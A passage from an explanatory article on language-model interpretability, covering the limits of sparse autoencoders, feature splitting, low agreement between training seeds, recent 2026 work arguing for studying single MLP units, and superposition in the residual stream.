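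Autoencoders also reconstruct a network's activity imperfectly. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated how much performance a language model lost when a good autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activity of one layer. The model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that converting lost performance into computing power is difficult because it depends on choosing the right scaling curve. The estimate also concerns autoencoders from 2024, but it shows how an apparently small reconstruction error can matter.

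### Splitting and changes between seeds

An autoencoder may divide one feature of the network into several entries, which is called *feature splitting*. Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder that does this can still score well on common evaluations. The loss function can encourage splitting. Suppose a layer represents two breeds of dog as (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), where the first number means "dog" and the second distinguishes the breeds.

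| Dictionary | Entries active for either breed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and a separate direction for each breed's difference | "Dog" 1, difference 0.5 | 1.5 |
| One direction for each whole breed | Breed 1.12 | 1.12 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the vectors perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the one with no entry for "dog". A researcher who found only entries for breeds might wrongly conclude that the layer does not represent dogs in general.

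Training with a different random seed can also change the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large autoencoders on the same activity from Llama 3 8B and found that different runs shared only about 30% of their features. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete and definitive list of what a model represents.

Low overlap between the features found with different random seeds is weak evidence that the individual features are false. If a network had a million features and each run found a random 100,000 of them, two runs would share only about 10% of their features, even though every feature was real. Features that recur across seeds are a better starting point, but recurrence does not prove that the network uses them, because every run has the same penalty and can produce the same error.

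The other negative results have limits too. The comparison with probes used properties that researchers had already labelled, where probes should do best, so it did not test whether autoencoders can suggest a property that nobody had thought of. The results for random networks and nearly random directions show that several common scores are too easy to do well on, but not that all trained dictionaries are equally uninformative.

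In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions a more basic assumption, that each feature has a direction and becomes stronger as activity moves along it. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. In another experiment, the sum of two vectors that each steered for one task steered for an unrelated task. Because these vectors were trained, they are not evidence that networks normally encode features this way, but they show that a direction that looks meaningful at one strength may have quite a different effect at another.

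### The return to single units

Each layer of a language model contains an *MLP block*. Each unit in the block takes a weighted sum of the block's input and applies a nonlinear function. It then multiplies the resulting value by a fixed *output vector* and adds the product to the *residual stream*, the activation vector that passes from layer to layer. The nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so a rotation that mixed the units would change the computation. This is a reason to study MLP units individually, but it does not apply to the entries of the residual stream.

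The best-known argument against studying single units is based on a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata, who helped develop the original interpretation, argued that it was wrong. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the unit detects a V shape common to both. This is plausible, but two groups of pictures often have something in common. A better test would be to show the network pictures that have the V shape but no cats or cars.

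Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but kept its size and training data the same. Almost none of the units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. This is stronger evidence than a new explanation for one unit, because it suggests that poor training of the deep layers, rather than the network's limited size, made many of the units hard to interpret.

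Cammarata treats the positive and negative values of each unit in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate "poles". Preliminary audits suggest that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparently mixed units seem to have developed from a simple function. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

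Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak responses and what one counts as a single job. It also depends on counting poles separately. In the earlier example of superposition, one unit had the value f₁ − f₂, which is positive for one feature and negative for the other, so that unit would have two perfectly clean poles. A high share of clean poles is therefore encouraging for interpretation but does not rule out superposition.

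### Effects on the output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates units and what they contribute. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B responds to texts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the unit promotes the word "John".

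Units contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A unit's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many units, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be encoded across many units while some of those units remain individually interpretable.

Shone and Dunlap used the *J-lens* to translate output vectors into words. It averages the effects of small changes in activity over many positions in texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to this average. Shone and Dunlap also switched units off and moved their outputs to other layers, so they did not rely on the lens alone. The 1% figure concerns what a unit contributes on one occasion, so it does not show that a unit has only one use.

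Other studies support the value of single units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP units give as sparse a description as autoencoders do, and traced circuits of about 100 units. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested whether written descriptions could predict a unit's activity. The descriptions distinguished passages that activated a unit from random text with 95% accuracy. Activity simulated from the descriptions also repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a unit.

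The simulation is the more demanding test because a description of a unit's most common use could do well against random text even if it missed several rarer uses. Tigges and colleagues concede that some units have several unrelated functions, and their descriptions work best when a unit is strongly active.

### How many units a model needs

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture of experts* model in which a router sends each word fragment to a few blocks of units, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert units' values to zero at each step, prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

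inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in error in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units, but a larger number of them.

| Model family | Model sizes (parameters) | Units needed per word fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
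| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These figures are consistent with the small circuits that Arora and colleagues found, because explaining one behaviour may take 100 units, while keeping all of a model's predictions almost unchanged takes many thousands. But the figures do show that clear units alone would not make a large model easy to understand. *Media Monitor* reports a similar objection from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

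The router can also make units look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal terms to one expert, the units there will seem to specialise in law because they rarely receive anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, and the units looked almost as selective. This test has not yet been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends less on which word it receives.

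Single units can already be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected units without labelled examples and steered models about as well as trained methods did. The units usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but better than keyword searches. Such uses may not require a complete decomposition. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models to work that could soon help with safety, such as monitoring a model's unwritten reasoning.

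### Superposition in the residual stream

Readable MLP units would not rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the MLP units, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs compression more.

The sizes of the layers support the second reason. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP units each, or 458,752 in total, and all of them write to a residual stream with 4,096 entries. Even if every unit had one function, their output vectors could not all be at right angles to one another. Sparse autoencoders may therefore still be useful for the residual stream, while single units may be a better starting point inside the MLP blocks.

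### Selective units and selective regions

The argument about units resembles the dispute about face-selective regions because both depend on where researchers draw the boundaries of a category. A unit's responses can decline gradually, as a face-selective region's responses do across the 720 object concepts. Cammarata describes a unit for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Researchers could describe both the region and the unit as either specialised or graded, depending on how much weight they give to weak responses.

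The resemblance between a unit and a brain region is limited. A unit is a real part of the network's computation, and later layers receive only its value. A region is a large group of neurons that researchers have marked out, and its average response may hide separate populations. Researchers also know exactly which vector a unit adds to the residual stream, but nobody has a comparable description of what the fusiform face area sends to the rest of the brain.

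Researchers can also test explanations of how selectivity arises. Cammarata could change InceptionV1's architecture and retrain it, which is impossible with a person's visual cortex. To rely less on judgement, researchers could describe a unit from one set of texts, then use that description to predict what happens when they switch the unit off while the network processes a second set. Repeating this with random directions would show how much of the success depends on choosing single units.
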